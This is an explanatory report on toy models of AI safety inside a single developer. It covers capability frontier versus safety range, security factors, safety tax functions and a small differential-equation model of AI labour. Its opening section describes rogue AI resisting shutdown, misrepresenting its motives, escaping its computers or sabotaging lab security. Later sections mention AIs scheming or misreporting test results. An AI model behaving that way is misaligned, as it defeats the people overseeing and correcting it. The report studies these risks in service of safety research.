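# Toy models of AI safety: labour, security and capability in a single developer

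## One developer, two lines and three security factors

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of their day, make their systems more powerful and also try to keep them safe. A small family of models describes how these two jobs interact inside one developer, meaning a single company or project that does both. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known of these models in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), and versions from 2026 express it in equations. His essay is the third in a series on the alignment problem, roughly the problem of getting the benefits of very powerful AI agents without losing control of them.

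Carlsmith calls his construction a toy model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes toy models as extremely simplified and strongly distorted pictures of their targets, which often include only a few causal factors and usually predict badly. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) points out that the name is not an insult. The boundary with other models is a matter of degree. One of the paper's standard examples is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Schelling scattered agents of two colours at random over a grid and let an agent move to an empty spot whenever fewer than about 30% of its neighbours shared its colour. After a few rounds the grid separates into blocks, although the agents would rather live in mixed neighbourhoods. Schelling left out income, schooling and the history of any actual city. His model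 shows how a mild preference can produce a strong pattern, but it would be poor at forecasting where people will live in Chicago. The models of AI safety similarly show how a few quantities interact, and their builders do not offer them as predictions of those quantities.

### What the developer is trying to avoid

The danger in Carlsmith's model is loss of control. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the first essay of the series, says an AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. It might resist being shut down, misrepresent its motives or abilities, try to escape from the computers it runs on, or gather resources without permission. Because power helps with many goals, AI systems with quite different aims could all have an incentive to behave this way. Loss of control is the extreme case, where this behaviour is so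 widespread, and the human response so inadequate, that people can no longer correct the rogue AIs, which become the dominant actors on the planet while humans are sidelined or dead.

Many AIs could go rogue separately, for unrelated reasons, and keep competing with one another while humans lose out to all of them, so loss of control does not require a single coordinated takeover. Voluntarily giving power to AIs does not count as loss of control under this definition, but it can make loss of control easier. For example, AIs that already do most of a laboratory's security work can more easily sabotage its cybersecurity.

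A developer could avoid loss of control by never building anything dangerous, so Carlsmith also tracks the benefits of superintelligence, by which he means AI vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task that leaves room for improvement. He uses "victory" for the outcome in which people avoid loss of control and gain access to the main benefits, and "costly non-failure" for the one in which they avoid loss of control but give up some of those benefits. He prefers victory but would accept costly non-failure if necessary. Access to the benefits often depends on elicitation, which means getting an AI system to do a task as well as it can, because even a harmless system may perform below its ability. The toy model leaves out elicitation and covers only safety.

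### Problem profile and competence profile

The model addresses what makes a civilisation succeed or fail at an alignment problem of a given difficulty. Carlsmith distinguishes the civilisation's *problem profile* from its *competence profile*. The problem profile is the set of technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, such as which kinds of training produce AIs that scheme against their developers, or how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an AI's reasoning legible to humans. People are uncertain about these facts and cannot change them. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which a civilisation would reach victory or costly non-failure, and people have much more control over it.

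The two combine in a simple sum. For every possible problem profile, multiply the probability of facing it by the probability of avoiding failure if one does face it, and add up the results:

$$P(\text{no failure}) = \sum_i P(\text{profile } i)\times P(\text{no failure} \mid \text{profile } i)$$

To illustrate how the sum behaves with invented numbers, suppose there are three profiles: easy (30% likely), medium (50%) and hard (20%). A civilisation avoids failure on them with probability 95%, 60% and 10% respectively. Its overall chance of avoiding failure is 0.285 + 0.30 + 0.02, or 60.5%. Raising the medium figure from 60% to 70% adds five percentage points, while raising the hard figure from 10% to 30% adds four. Which improvement is the better use of effort depends on how much effort each one takes.

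This is why Carlsmith sets the marginal goal of raising competence wherever an extra unit of effort does the most expected good, which he distinguishes from the goal of being safe whatever the problem profile turns out to be. People who insist on "provably safe" systems may neglect less ambitious methods that would have helped. Someone who plans for a world where a sudden breakthrough lets anybody turn an old iPhone into a world-conquering superintelligence may end up favouring a highly coercive global government, with all its other drawbacks. But Carlsmith also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and complains that many approaches amount to a plan to die if it is.

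### The two lines

Carlsmith uses the toy model to explain what competence consists in. He draws it as a diagram with one axis, a rough scale of "AI capability". The scale covers both what the systems can do and what their developer lets them do, for example through the tools and access it gives them.

This scale has two lines. The *capability frontier* marks the most powerful AI systems that the developer has built or deployed. The *safety range* marks the most powerful systems that it can build or deploy safely. The model's rule is that the capability frontier must stay within the safety range. Carlsmith does not name the distance between them. This report calls it the *safety margin*, which is the safety range minus the capability frontier. The developer breaks the rule when the margin falls below zero.

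As an example with invented numbers, if the capability frontier is at 40 and the safety range is at 55, the safety margin is 15. The developer can train a system at 50 and still have a margin of 5, but a system at 60 would take the margin to −5, past what the developer can handle. The developer may well have the computing power and know-how to build that system tomorrow, but the rule is that it should not do so until the safety range has risen enough to cover it.

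No deployment is perfectly safe, so "safely" has to be defined by some standard. Carlsmith says the model works with any standard, such as a given probability of failure. A stricter standard lowers the upper line. A developer that tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe might have a safety range of 55. With the same techniques but a tolerance of 0.1%, its range might be only 45, and it could not safely deploy the system at 50. A model that runs through time can express the danger as a *hazard*, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year.

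Carlsmith says the positions of the lines in his diagram are "just illustrative", so they don't show where any actual developer stands. Somebody who thinks the problem profile is easy would draw the safety range far up the scale, and somebody who thinks AI development is safe by default might not draw it at all. The single scale is also a simplification, since AI capability has many dimensions, but he thinks the idea still applies. Some regions of capability space are unsafe, and the developer has to keep out of them.

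### What the three security factors do

Three abilities determine whether the developer keeps to the rule. Carlsmith calls them *security factors*, though the term does not refer to computer security in particular.

*Safety progress* is growth in the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. It raises the safety range and reduces the resources needed to reach any given level of capability safely. A developer can make safety progress by learning to control what an AI is motivated to do, or by arranging the AI's incentives so that it benefits from cooperating. The developer can also restrict what a badly motivated AI could get away with, either in its immediate operating environment or by "hardening" the wider world against attack. In the example above, enough of this work might raise the safety range from 55 to 65, which would make the system at 60 permissible.

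*Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step in capability is. With it, the developer can tell where the lines are and where the next step would put them, but it moves neither line by itself. Examples include tests for dangerous capabilities and motivations (usually called evals), forecasts from scaling laws or expert judgement, and better scientific understanding of AI in general. Carlsmith adds safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Without good risk evaluation, a developer might know only that its safety range lies somewhere between 45 and 65. It then couldn't say whether a system at 50 is safe, even if the true value is 55. Carlsmith notes that this factor overlaps with safety progress, because making a system safe and knowing whether it is safe are closely related.

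*Capability restraint* is the ability to hold back or redirect capability development when safety requires it, and it acts on the capability frontier. Its most obvious source is the developer's own caution. Restraint can also come from outside, through limits on the developer's computing power, money or talent, verifiable mutual commitments, government enforcement, and social pressure such as protests, boycotts or divestment.

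Carlsmith returned to this factor in March 2026 in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote in a personal capacity while working at the AI company Anthropic. His basic case for restraint is that safety progress takes time. He argues that a developer without enough time to make the next generation of systems safe will fail, even when AIs do most of the safety research. He warns against picturing restraint as one long pause that ends once somebody has solved the problem, and prefers standards that a developer must meet before moving to each new level of capability. Restraint can also mean steering development, for example towards narrower or less agentic systems that bring many of the same benefits.

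To build superintelligence safely, the developer needs to make enough safety progress to bring it within the safety range. Until then, the developer needs risk evaluation accurate enough to identify what is unsafe, and enough restraint to avoid it. Carlsmith acknowledges that this sounds simplistic, comparing it to advice to climb Everest by going up and not falling. The developer could also avoid the problem through restraint alone, by never building superintelligent agents.

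He offers an analogy for how the factors fit together. An expedition is heading into a dark cave, parts of which are covered in toxic slime that releases poison gas when touched. A heat-lamp can melt the slime without releasing the gas, but the slime is hard to see and the explorers have only a weak flashlight. The slime stands for loss of control, the heat-lamp for safety progress and the flashlight for risk evaluation. Capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stay where they are until they have melted the slime ahead of them, or to walk around it. Even with an excellent lamp, the explorers can die if they cannot see where to point it or do not wait for it to melt the slime.

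### From one developer to a civilisation

There are many AI developers, and Carlsmith brings the others in as soon as he has explained the model for one. The order makes sense because he defines the larger thing in terms of the smaller. A civilisation's safety progress, for him, is whatever ultimately determines the safety progress of each individual actor in it, and the same goes for the other two factors. So the single developer has to come first. Some of what determines its position is its own doing. The rest is collective, such as published safety research, shared methods for testing, and the norms and laws that bind it from outside. A developer can add to this common stock too, by sharing its research or taking part in schemes of governance. (With rivals in the picture, one developer's caution no longer guarantees safety.)

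He also uses a catch-all term, *backdrop capacity*, for roughly how strong and functional a civilisation is in general. It includes wealth and technological progress, health and education, the quality of public discussion, the trustworthiness of institutions, skill at resolving conflicts, and virtues such as prudence and integrity. It influences the three security factors in many ways, often indirectly. Advanced AI might improve backdrop capacity a lot, or degrade it.

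### Who does the work

Improving any of these abilities takes labour, especially cognitive labour. Carlsmith focuses on labour, though it is not the only input, because AI may provide new and more powerful kinds of it. This labour has three sources.

Of the three sources of labour, human labour is the familiar one. *AI labour* is research and other cognitive work done by AI systems, both present-day and future, more advanced ones. Carlsmith concedes that "labour" may sound odd for what today's systems do, but expects the word to fit better as they improve. *Enhanced human labour* is human work of significantly higher quality than any now available. It might come from biological interventions, brain-computer interfaces or whole brain emulation, which is a computer copy of a human brain faithful enough to preserve the person's abilities and motivations.

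A brain emulation runs on a computer, so people could run it very fast and make many copies, as they could with an AI. Carlsmith still counts it as human labour, because it inherits human motivations by default, and many people expect those to be easier to trust. An emulation too crude to preserve them would count as AI labour. Carlsmith is wary of taking much comfort from human motivations, though. He thinks people can live with one another largely because society limits what any individual can do, and that an enhanced human with the power to take over might not be safe either.

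Carlsmith uses the sources of labour and the security factors to describe rival strategies, each of which aims first at some intermediate milestone, or "waystation". By his account, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group deeply pessimistic about alignment, favour a global pause first and enhanced human labour second. In the model's terms, they would hold the capability frontier still until better workers are available. Another strategy aims at automated alignment researchers, AI systems that could help significantly to make more advanced systems safe. Carlsmith thinks an especially important place to slow down is the *sweet spot* for this work, a band of capability in which AI systems can greatly help with safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures against them.

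## What the capability frontier and the safety range measure

Carlsmith's rule compares two positions on a single scale. How clear the result is depends on what the scale measures and on what "able to deploy safely" means. In a footnote, Carlsmith lists complications he left out: capability has many dimensions, building a system differs from deploying it, safety differs from elicitation, and risk varies in both probability and severity.

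### Capability in more than one dimension

Suppose an AI system gets one score for its scientific knowledge and another for its ability to act alone over long periods. A developer might be able to safely run a system that scores 80 on knowledge and 20 on autonomy, but not one that scores 50 and 60. Neither system is more capable on both scores, so the developer has a region of safe combinations instead of a single "most powerful" system that it can run safely. How far the developer is from the edge of that region depends on whether it increases knowledge, autonomy or both.

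Anthony Aguirre, for example, proposes giving up on systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith counts this kind of steering as restraint. He guesses that the trade-offs will be more severe than supporters of such strategies tend to hope, but he thinks that treating capability as one-dimensional can hide the option altogether.

The single scale loses less information if capabilities rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks (standard tests) rank AI models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and it was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. A separate Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that one weighted combination of the scores captured about half of their variance. A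 second, much weaker pattern distinguished models that were good at carrying out computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, most of them versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. The difference matters for the safety range. In a deep world, training a model to be better at science also makes it better at hacking, so a single capability axis loses little information, and developers have a hard time steering which abilities improve. In a contingent world, a developer could choose not to do the work that improves hacking. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the contingent view.

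The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) found that four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one. At the end of August 2026, its estimates put the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge, while human experts still led on abstract puzzles. The evidence is thin because only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had scores. Most of the Lab's runs agreed only after it assumed an ordering of the human groups and some improvement from one release to the next. Still, "human-level" clearly doesn't refer to a single point on Carlsmith's scale.

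Even a good single axis may only rank systems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that existing measures can usually indicate which of two systems is more capable, but not by how much. One of its examples uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, that one update was a greater advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. If capability is instead measured in doublings of the time horizon, the update was an advance of about 1.3 doublings.

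The safety margin is the safety range minus the capability frontier, so it has the same problem. For example, if the frontier moves from 40 to 60 and the range from 55 to 72, the margin shrinks from 15 to 12. Squaring every figure and dividing by 100 leaves all the systems in the same order, but the frontier then moves from 16 to 36 and the range from 30.25 to 51.84, so the margin grows from 14.25 to 15.84. The developer is inside its safety range on both scales, but whether its position is improving depends on the scale. Without a reason to prefer one scale, only the sign of the margin is meaningful. Any example that uses the size of a margin assumes a scale on which equal numerical differences represent equal differences in capability.

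### Building, deploying and eliciting

Carlsmith's definitions don't distinguish building a model from deploying it. Separating them gives the developer two frontiers, one for what it has trained and one for what it has put to use. His scale already covers part of the difference because it counts tools and access as well as ability. The same trained model might score 45 in a sealed test environment and 58 once it has internet access and permission to change the company's code. A developer with a safety range of 55 could then build and study the model, but could not give it those permissions. Granting them inside the company would break the rule even if no customer had seen the model.

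*AI for AI safety*, the next essay in the series, returns to elicitation. Carlsmith argues that to get safety research out of AI systems, a developer must be able to draw out the relevant abilities as well as prevent the systems from taking power. In effect, this adds another line for the level of work the developer can obtain. A developer with its frontier at 50 and its range at 55 obeys the rule, so its systems are safe. But they are not much help if they do safety research only as well as a fully cooperative system at 35 would. Poor elicitation also distorts risk evaluation, because testers who see performance at 35 may conclude that the frontier is at 35.

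### Degrees of risk

The safety range depends on the tolerated probability of catastrophe and on how severe the catastrophe would be. A developer might have one safety range for AI systems that misreport their test results and a much higher one for AI systems that take over.

The developer then has to choose a line, and a sensible choice depends on the harm done by waiting. Carlsmith estimates this for an idealised pause that is fully effective and has no side effects. He assumes a death rate of about 0.75% a year for people now alive, and a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or ruins its future) from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to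 achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

Under a fixed standard of 1%, a developer facing a risk of 1.1% must wait and one facing 0.9% may proceed, regardless of how much a delay would reduce the risk. Carlsmith therefore objects to very high absolute standards for ending a pause, such as a formal proof of safety, when they ignore how fast safety work is still reducing the risk.

### What "able" means

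The footnote also mentions the standard for being "able" to do something safely. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, pressed Carlsmith on this and distinguished three meanings. In the first, the safety range is the most capable system that a company could safely deploy if it did everything right by the best current understanding. Wentworth thinks no company of more than about ten people has ever done this in a new field. The second assumes only as much internal coordination as the company realistically has. In the third, the range is the most capable system that the company can actually aim for without everyone dying.

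Suppose a company has 800 employees and its best system has a capability of 40. If it applied existing techniques without mistakes, it could handle a system at 60. But its monitoring team is short of staff, product managers obtain exemptions from the testing schedule, and a known fault in the logs goes unrepaired for three weeks. With these failings, it could handle a system at 48. When a launch date approaches, executives also overrule the people who raise alarms, and training runs sometimes produce a stronger system than planned. Once these habits are included, the highest target the company would survive is 38.

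| Reading | Safety range | Safety margin, frontier at 40 | New system at 45 | New system at 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Ideal | 60 | +20 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Organisational | 48 | +8 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Survival | 38 | −2 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Depending on the reading, the same company is either 20 points inside its range or already 2 points outside it. What counts as safety progress also depends on the reading. A newly published technique for controlling AI systems raises the ideal range at once, but it raises the organisational range only when the company's staff use it. Hiring enough people to monitor the systems leaves the ideal range unchanged and raises the other two.

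Under the survival reading, Carlsmith's three security factors overlap. The safety range would already depend on whether executives listen to warnings and stop in time, which he counts under risk evaluation and capability restraint. A company could not then have a high safety range and poor restraint, because the poor restraint would lower the range. His own usage fits the other readings better. He allows that a developer that "can" build something safely may still choose an unsafe way to build it, which would be a contradiction if "can" meant that the developer will survive. The organisational reading looks the most useful for judging an actual company, because the ideal reading gives the company credit for work that its staff will not do.

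Carlsmith replied that he had noted this ambiguity in his footnote. He had tried versions of the model that included more of the complications, but decided to give up some subtlety to keep it simple. He gave a similar answer to Wentworth's questions about risk evaluation, such as who does the analysis, how it reaches the people in charge and why they would act on it. He thought specifying all this would add too much detail.

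### Whether the two lines belong apart

Wentworth also asked why the model tracks the frontier and the range separately, given that they are far from independent. (His broader charge, that the categories describe a debate and not the world, is a different argument.) There are many ways to describe two quantities. Write $F$ for the capability frontier and $R$ for the safety range. A modeller could instead use the safety margin $M$ and the midpoint $A$:

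$$M = R - F, \qquad A = \frac{R+F}{2}$$

$F$ and $R$ determine $M$ and $A$, and vice versa. If $F$ is 40 and $R$ is 55, the margin $M$ is 15 and the midpoint $A$ is 47.5. Suppose that research into how models work helps the developer make them both stronger and safer, raising $F$ and $R$ by 10 each. This is simpler to describe with $M$ and $A$, because only the midpoint changes, rising by 10. Research that raises only the safety range by 10 is simpler to describe with $F$ and $R$, because only $R$ changes, while the margin rises by 10 and the midpoint by 5.

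Wentworth would accept the separation if the two lines were mostly independent, or if most interventions moved only one of them. He doubts either is true. He objects less to treating risk evaluation as its own category, because in many kinds of problems, people can separate finding out the facts from acting on them.

Carlsmith conceded that the lines are not independent. He found it natural to think that risk rises with the frontier and that the ability to make AI systems safe has to keep up. He was not sure he understood Wentworth's alternatives or how they would improve matters, and he said that such choices involve a lot of taste. He hoped his use of the lines in later essays would show their value.

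This reply defends the lines as convenient but does not meet Wentworth's test. The margin alone is enough to check the safety rule, but a modeller still needs one of the levels for other purposes. A developer with its lines at 10 and 25 has the same margin as one with its lines at 40 and 55, but it has much weaker AI systems to help with its research. The frontier and the margin are therefore enough, and their sum is the safety range. Drawing two lines is harmless in itself, but it would be a mistake to infer from the drawing that a developer can raise one line without moving the other.

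### Advancing to an estimate

A developer can only estimate its safety range, and it can leave a buffer in case the estimate is wrong. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer.

Suppose the estimate equals the true safety range plus a random error. The error follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The developer advances to its estimate minus a buffer $b$. If the true range is 55, the estimate is 68 and the buffer is 10, the developer advances to 58 and overshoots by 3. In general it overshoots whenever the error is larger than the buffer, so

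$$P(\text{overshoot}) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{b}{10}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$.

With no buffer, the developer overshoots 50% of the time. A buffer of 10 reduces this to 16%, and a buffer of 20 reduces it to 2.3%. But with a buffer of 20, the developer stops on average 20 points short of what it could safely have built. If better risk evaluation halves the standard deviation to 5, a buffer of 10 is enough to reach 2.3%. The developer can then go 10 points further at the same risk of overshooting, although the true safety range has not changed.

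A small risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If the developer makes ten decisions with independent errors, each with a 2.3% chance of overshooting, the chance of at least one overshoot is

$$1-(1-0.023)^{10}\approx 0.21$$

or about 21%. To bring the total for all ten back down to 2.3%, the developer would need a buffer of about 28 each time. Independence is a strong assumption here. If one faulty test produces the same error in every decision, the chance of at least one overshoot stays at 2.3%, but a developer that overshoots once will do so all ten times.

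Other errors also make a buffer less effective. If tests overrate the safety range by 10 on average, a buffer of 20 works like a buffer of 10, and the chance of overshooting goes back to 16%. The developer may also misjudge how capable its next system will be. If that forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, the combined standard deviation is about 14, and a buffer of 20 leaves an 8% chance of overshooting.

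Overshooting breaks the safety standard but doesn't necessarily cause a catastrophe. If the standard allows a 1% chance of catastrophe, a developer slightly beyond its range faces a chance slightly above 1%. The risk further out depends on how steeply the danger rises, which the two lines don't measure.

European regulation contains a version of the buffer. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers quantify a "safety margin" before they release a model, taking account of earlier gaps in their evaluations. METR's (2025) outline for company safety frameworks, which draws on the code, also lists "appropriate safety margins". In both documents the phrase means an allowance for error, not the distance between Carlsmith's lines.

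### Safety tax functions

Neither line measures the extra cost of making sure that an AI system is aligned, which researchers often call an alignment tax or safety tax. This cost can include developer time, computing power or lost performance as well as money (LessWrong, *Alignment Tax*). The word "tax" suggests that developers give up a constant share of their resources forever, whereas "solving" alignment suggests a one-time effort. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) covers both cases by letting the tax vary with capability.

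For each capability level $C$ of a dangerous technology, he considers the safety level $S(C)$ that people need to avert the danger. In a once-and-done problem, $S(C)$ levels off after somebody finds a solution. Builders who learn to use fire-resistant materials, for example, can keep using them in much larger buildings. In an ongoing problem, $S(C)$ keeps rising. Computer security is an ongoing problem because each advance in the underlying infrastructure opens new routes for attack. Many cases are mixed. Error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals, but they make communication slightly less efficient for as long as people use them.

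Cotton-Barratt suggests measuring both quantities by the total resources that people have put into them, such as dollars or researcher-months. The required tax is then a ratio:

$$t(C)=\frac{S(C)}{C}$$

The invented figures below describe a technology whose required tax rises and then falls.

| Total spent on capability | Total safety spending required | Required tax |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
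| $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 10% |

A developer that always pays a 10% tax is barely safe at the $10 billion level. At $100 billion, it has spent $10 billion on safety but needs $50 billion. At $1 trillion it would be safe again, if it had survived that long. To stay safe between $10 billion and $100 billion, it would have to spend $49 billion on safety alongside the $90 billion on capability, so safety would take more than a third of its total spending over that stretch.

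Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of this peak probably matters most for whether people can coordinate to keep paying the tax. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, while one of 1,000 times the spending on capability would take very serious coordination. He puts suddenness next, since almost all additional work may have to go into safety for a while after a large jump in capability. How long the peak lasts also matters, as does the level where the tax finally settles, which he calls the asymptote.

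He expects the tax to approach an asymptote because, once the technology is mature, nothing general is left to discover about making it stronger or safer, and only the running costs of safety remain. Before that point, developers also have to pay for safety research. Weak early versions need little protection, so the tax should usually be highest in the middle. The tax could also have several peaks, or never rise above its final level.

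In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt places the likely peak for AI in the period of mild to moderate superintelligence. He thinks systems about as capable as humans at research and strategic planning would struggle to build an independent power base or a secret laboratory. By the time of strong superintelligence, earlier systems would probably have worked out much of the theory of alignment. In between, AI might automate capability research well before safety research, partly because good measures of success are easier to design for capability. He is not very confident about any of this.

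Whether the tax falls as expected after its peak depends partly on whether later systems will be good at the kind of philosophical reasoning that safety research may need. Will Aldred, commenting on the essay, gave only a 30 or 40% chance that superintelligence would have this competence by default. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was relying on something weaker, namely skill at questions that have empirical answers but that nobody can yet test directly. He thought developers could select for that skill in toy settings where they already know the answers. If he is wrong, the tax could stay high much longer.

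Cotton-Barratt replaces the division into safe and unsafe with contours, each showing the tax that would keep risk at a given level. Suppose that at the $100 billion level a tax of 5% leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe, a tax of 50% leaves 1%, and a tax of 300% leaves 0.1%. A developer willing to pay 20% faces a risk between 1% and 10%. When engineers understand a danger well, extra safety mostly means redundancy, so the contours lie close together. For AI they may lie far apart, because people have little idea how hard it is to make AI safe.

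The tax function and the safety range connect through what the developer has already spent on safety. If that total is $s$, and the developer spent it well, the safety range is the highest capability level whose requirement it has met:

$$R=\max\{C : S(C)\le s\}$$

In the table, $1 billion of safety spending puts the safety range at the $10 billion level of capability, and $50 billion puts it at the $100 billion level. The safety range is thus one point on the curve. A developer that knows only this point cannot tell whether making the next increase in capability safe will cost $1 billion or $50 billion, whether the safety requirement will level off, or how much a stricter standard would add. A developer that knew the whole curve could start saving for the point where the requirement peaks.

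But unlike the tax function, the two lines show where a developer stands now and give risk evaluation and restraint separate roles. The tax function assigns a requirement to each level of capability, but it does not describe how a developer finds out what that requirement is, or what makes the developer stop if it has not met the requirement. Wentworth's ambiguity also reappears in the condition that the developer spent its money well, since an ideal company would get more safety from the same budget than a disorganised one.

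The tax function also omits time. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some safety work may become possible only once capability reaches a certain level, and that some may take a while to think through. A developer could raise its safety spending to the required ratio within a month, but its researchers would have had only that month to study the models.

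## How labour moves both lines

Researchers with one month to make a new AI system safe can do more if other AI systems share the work. Researchers building the next, more powerful system get the same help. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes these two uses of AI labour as feedback loops.

In the capability loop, the developer uses its AI systems to do AI research, which produces more capable systems that do better AI research. Carlsmith is most scared of scenarios where this loop makes capabilities escalate very quickly, which is often called an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion can happen without any system rewriting its own code, and long before AI has taken over every job in the economy. Human researchers also raise the frontier, and Carlsmith notes that they could build a dangerous system with little help from AI.

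In the safety loop, the developer strengthens its security factors using AI systems that it can already run safely. It can then safely run more capable systems, which do better safety work. Carlsmith thinks the most important use of this labour is automated alignment research, in which AI systems come up with ideas, criticise them, run experiments and interpret the results. Other uses include securing software against break-ins by rogue AIs, improving forecasts of risk, and developing technology to check whether companies are respecting a limit on AI development. Alignment research and better security raise the safety range, better forecasts help with risk evaluation, and the checking technology helps with restraint.

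The safety loop can therefore keep the frontier within the safety range by outpacing the capability loop or by restraining it. But a developer that holds its frontier still also stops getting better AI workers for its safety research.

### The comparability argument

Carlsmith argues that safety work has to benefit from AI labour in a way comparable to capability work. Written out as premises, his argument is roughly this:

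1. Developers will be able to put huge and growing amounts of high-quality AI labour into capability research.
2. On a fairly hard problem profile, the safety range has to rise a lot to stay above the frontier, and it rises only if somebody does the work.
3. If humans have to do most of that work, or if it has to wait for them, the safety range will rise much more slowly than the frontier.
4. Nobody holds capability research back by a large amount for a long time.

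It follows that the developer will soon have systems too capable for it to control.

The conclusion depends on the claim about problem profiles. If alignment is easy, human researchers may be able to keep the safety range above the frontier by themselves. The claim about capability research could also be wrong, because AI labour might be limited by a shortage of computing power or data, in which case the frontier would advance at about its present speed.

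The argument leaves open whether AI labour can do safety work. Some people think such labour will be unhelpful or unsafe until humans make radical progress on alignment. They can accept every premise and conclude that the world needs a long pause. Carlsmith favours using AI labour, because he is fairly optimistic about automated alignment research and doubts that large amounts of restraint are achievable. He would put a heavy burden of proof on any strategy that gives up on AI labour in advance. He still wants restraint, to give safety research more time.

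"Comparable" could mean that AI must help safety research exactly as much as capability research, or that half as much would be enough.

### A model with two growth rates

Carlsmith writes no equations for the loops. The small model that follows is this report's own, and all its numbers are invented. Let $C$ be the capability frontier and $R$ the safety range, with time in months:

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=h_c+aC,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=h_s+bC$$

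Human researchers raise the frontier by $h_c$ points a month and the safety range by $h_s$ points. AI labour adds $aC$ points to the frontier and $bC$ points to the range, so it contributes more to both as the systems improve. The equations assume the developer can safely use its best systems for safety work, so they apply only while the frontier is inside the range.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the speed at which the safety margin $M=R-C$ changes:

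$$\frac{dM}{dt}=(h_s-h_c)-(a-b)C$$

To find the margin at a later date, we need the sum of $C$ over the whole period. The first equation supplies it, because everything the frontier has gained beyond $h_ct$ must have come from AI labour:

$$\int_0^t C\,ds=\frac{C(t)-C(0)-h_ct}{a}$$

Putting this into the equation for the margin gives

$$M(t)=M(0)+\left(h_s-\frac{b}{a}h_c\right)t-\left(1-\frac{b}{a}\right)\bigl(C(t)-C(0)\bigr)$$

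where the frontier itself follows

$$C(t)=\left(C(0)+\frac{h_c}{a}\right)e^{at}-\frac{h_c}{a}$$

The middle term of the margin equation grows linearly, while the last term grows exponentially. If $b$ is smaller than $a$, the last term eventually outweighs the other two, however large the initial margin is and however many people work on safety.

Suppose the frontier starts at 10 and the safety range at 20. Human researchers add 1 point a month to each, and $a$ is 0.1 per month. At the start, AI labour therefore contributes as much to capability research as humans do.

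| AI's help with safety, $b$ | Margin after 3 months | Margin after 6 months | Margin gone after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6.0 | −0.4 | 5.8 months |
| 0.05 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 9.0 months |
| 0.09 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 19.4 months |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | Never |

(The −0.4 applies the formula slightly past the point where the margin runs out.)

AI labour that is half as useful for safety as for capability gives the developer about three more months. Without any AI help for safety, the developer could gain the same three months by starting with a margin of 20 instead of 10. Doubling the human contribution to safety would help slightly less, making the margin last 8.6 months. Even if AI labour is 90% as useful for safety as for capability, the margin runs out in month 19, when the frontier has reached about 129.

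Slowing capability research changes the result a great deal. Suppose $b$ is 0.05 and the developer runs capability research at half speed, which halves both $h_c$ and $a$. The ratio $b/a$ is now 1, so the exponential term disappears and the margin grows by 0.5 points a month.

The same equations show how much restraint the developer needs in general. If it runs capability research at a fraction $\rho$ of full speed, the margin does not shrink as long as

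$$\rho\le\frac{h_s+bC}{h_c+aC}$$

With no AI help for safety, the developer has to slow down to 50% of full speed when its frontier is at 10 and to 10% when it is at 90, and the permitted speed keeps falling towards zero as the systems improve. With $b$ at 0.05, the permitted speed falls from 75% to 55% over the same range and never goes below 50%. This gives Carlsmith's "comparable" a more exact meaning. Safety research can benefit less than capability research if the developer accepts a slowdown, and its permitted speed, as a fraction of full speed, approaches $b/a$ in the long run.

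### What depends on the linear form

The margin stays at exactly 10 because of the equations' assumption that a system twice as capable does twice as much for both kinds of research. If AI's contribution to safety instead grew with the square root of capability, it could start out equal to the contribution to capability, at 1 point a month, and still fall behind. With the other numbers unchanged, the margin would be gone after about 10.4 months. Equal contributions today are therefore weak evidence that they will stay equal. Safety could also pull ahead, if very capable systems helped safety research disproportionately more than mediocre ones.

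The constant margin also depends on the choice of scale. At the start, the range is twice as high as the frontier. When the frontier reaches 190, the range is 200, only about 5% higher. If the errors in the developer's safety tests grow with capability, a margin of 10 offers much less protection then. The month in which the two lines cross is more robust because it is the same on any scale.

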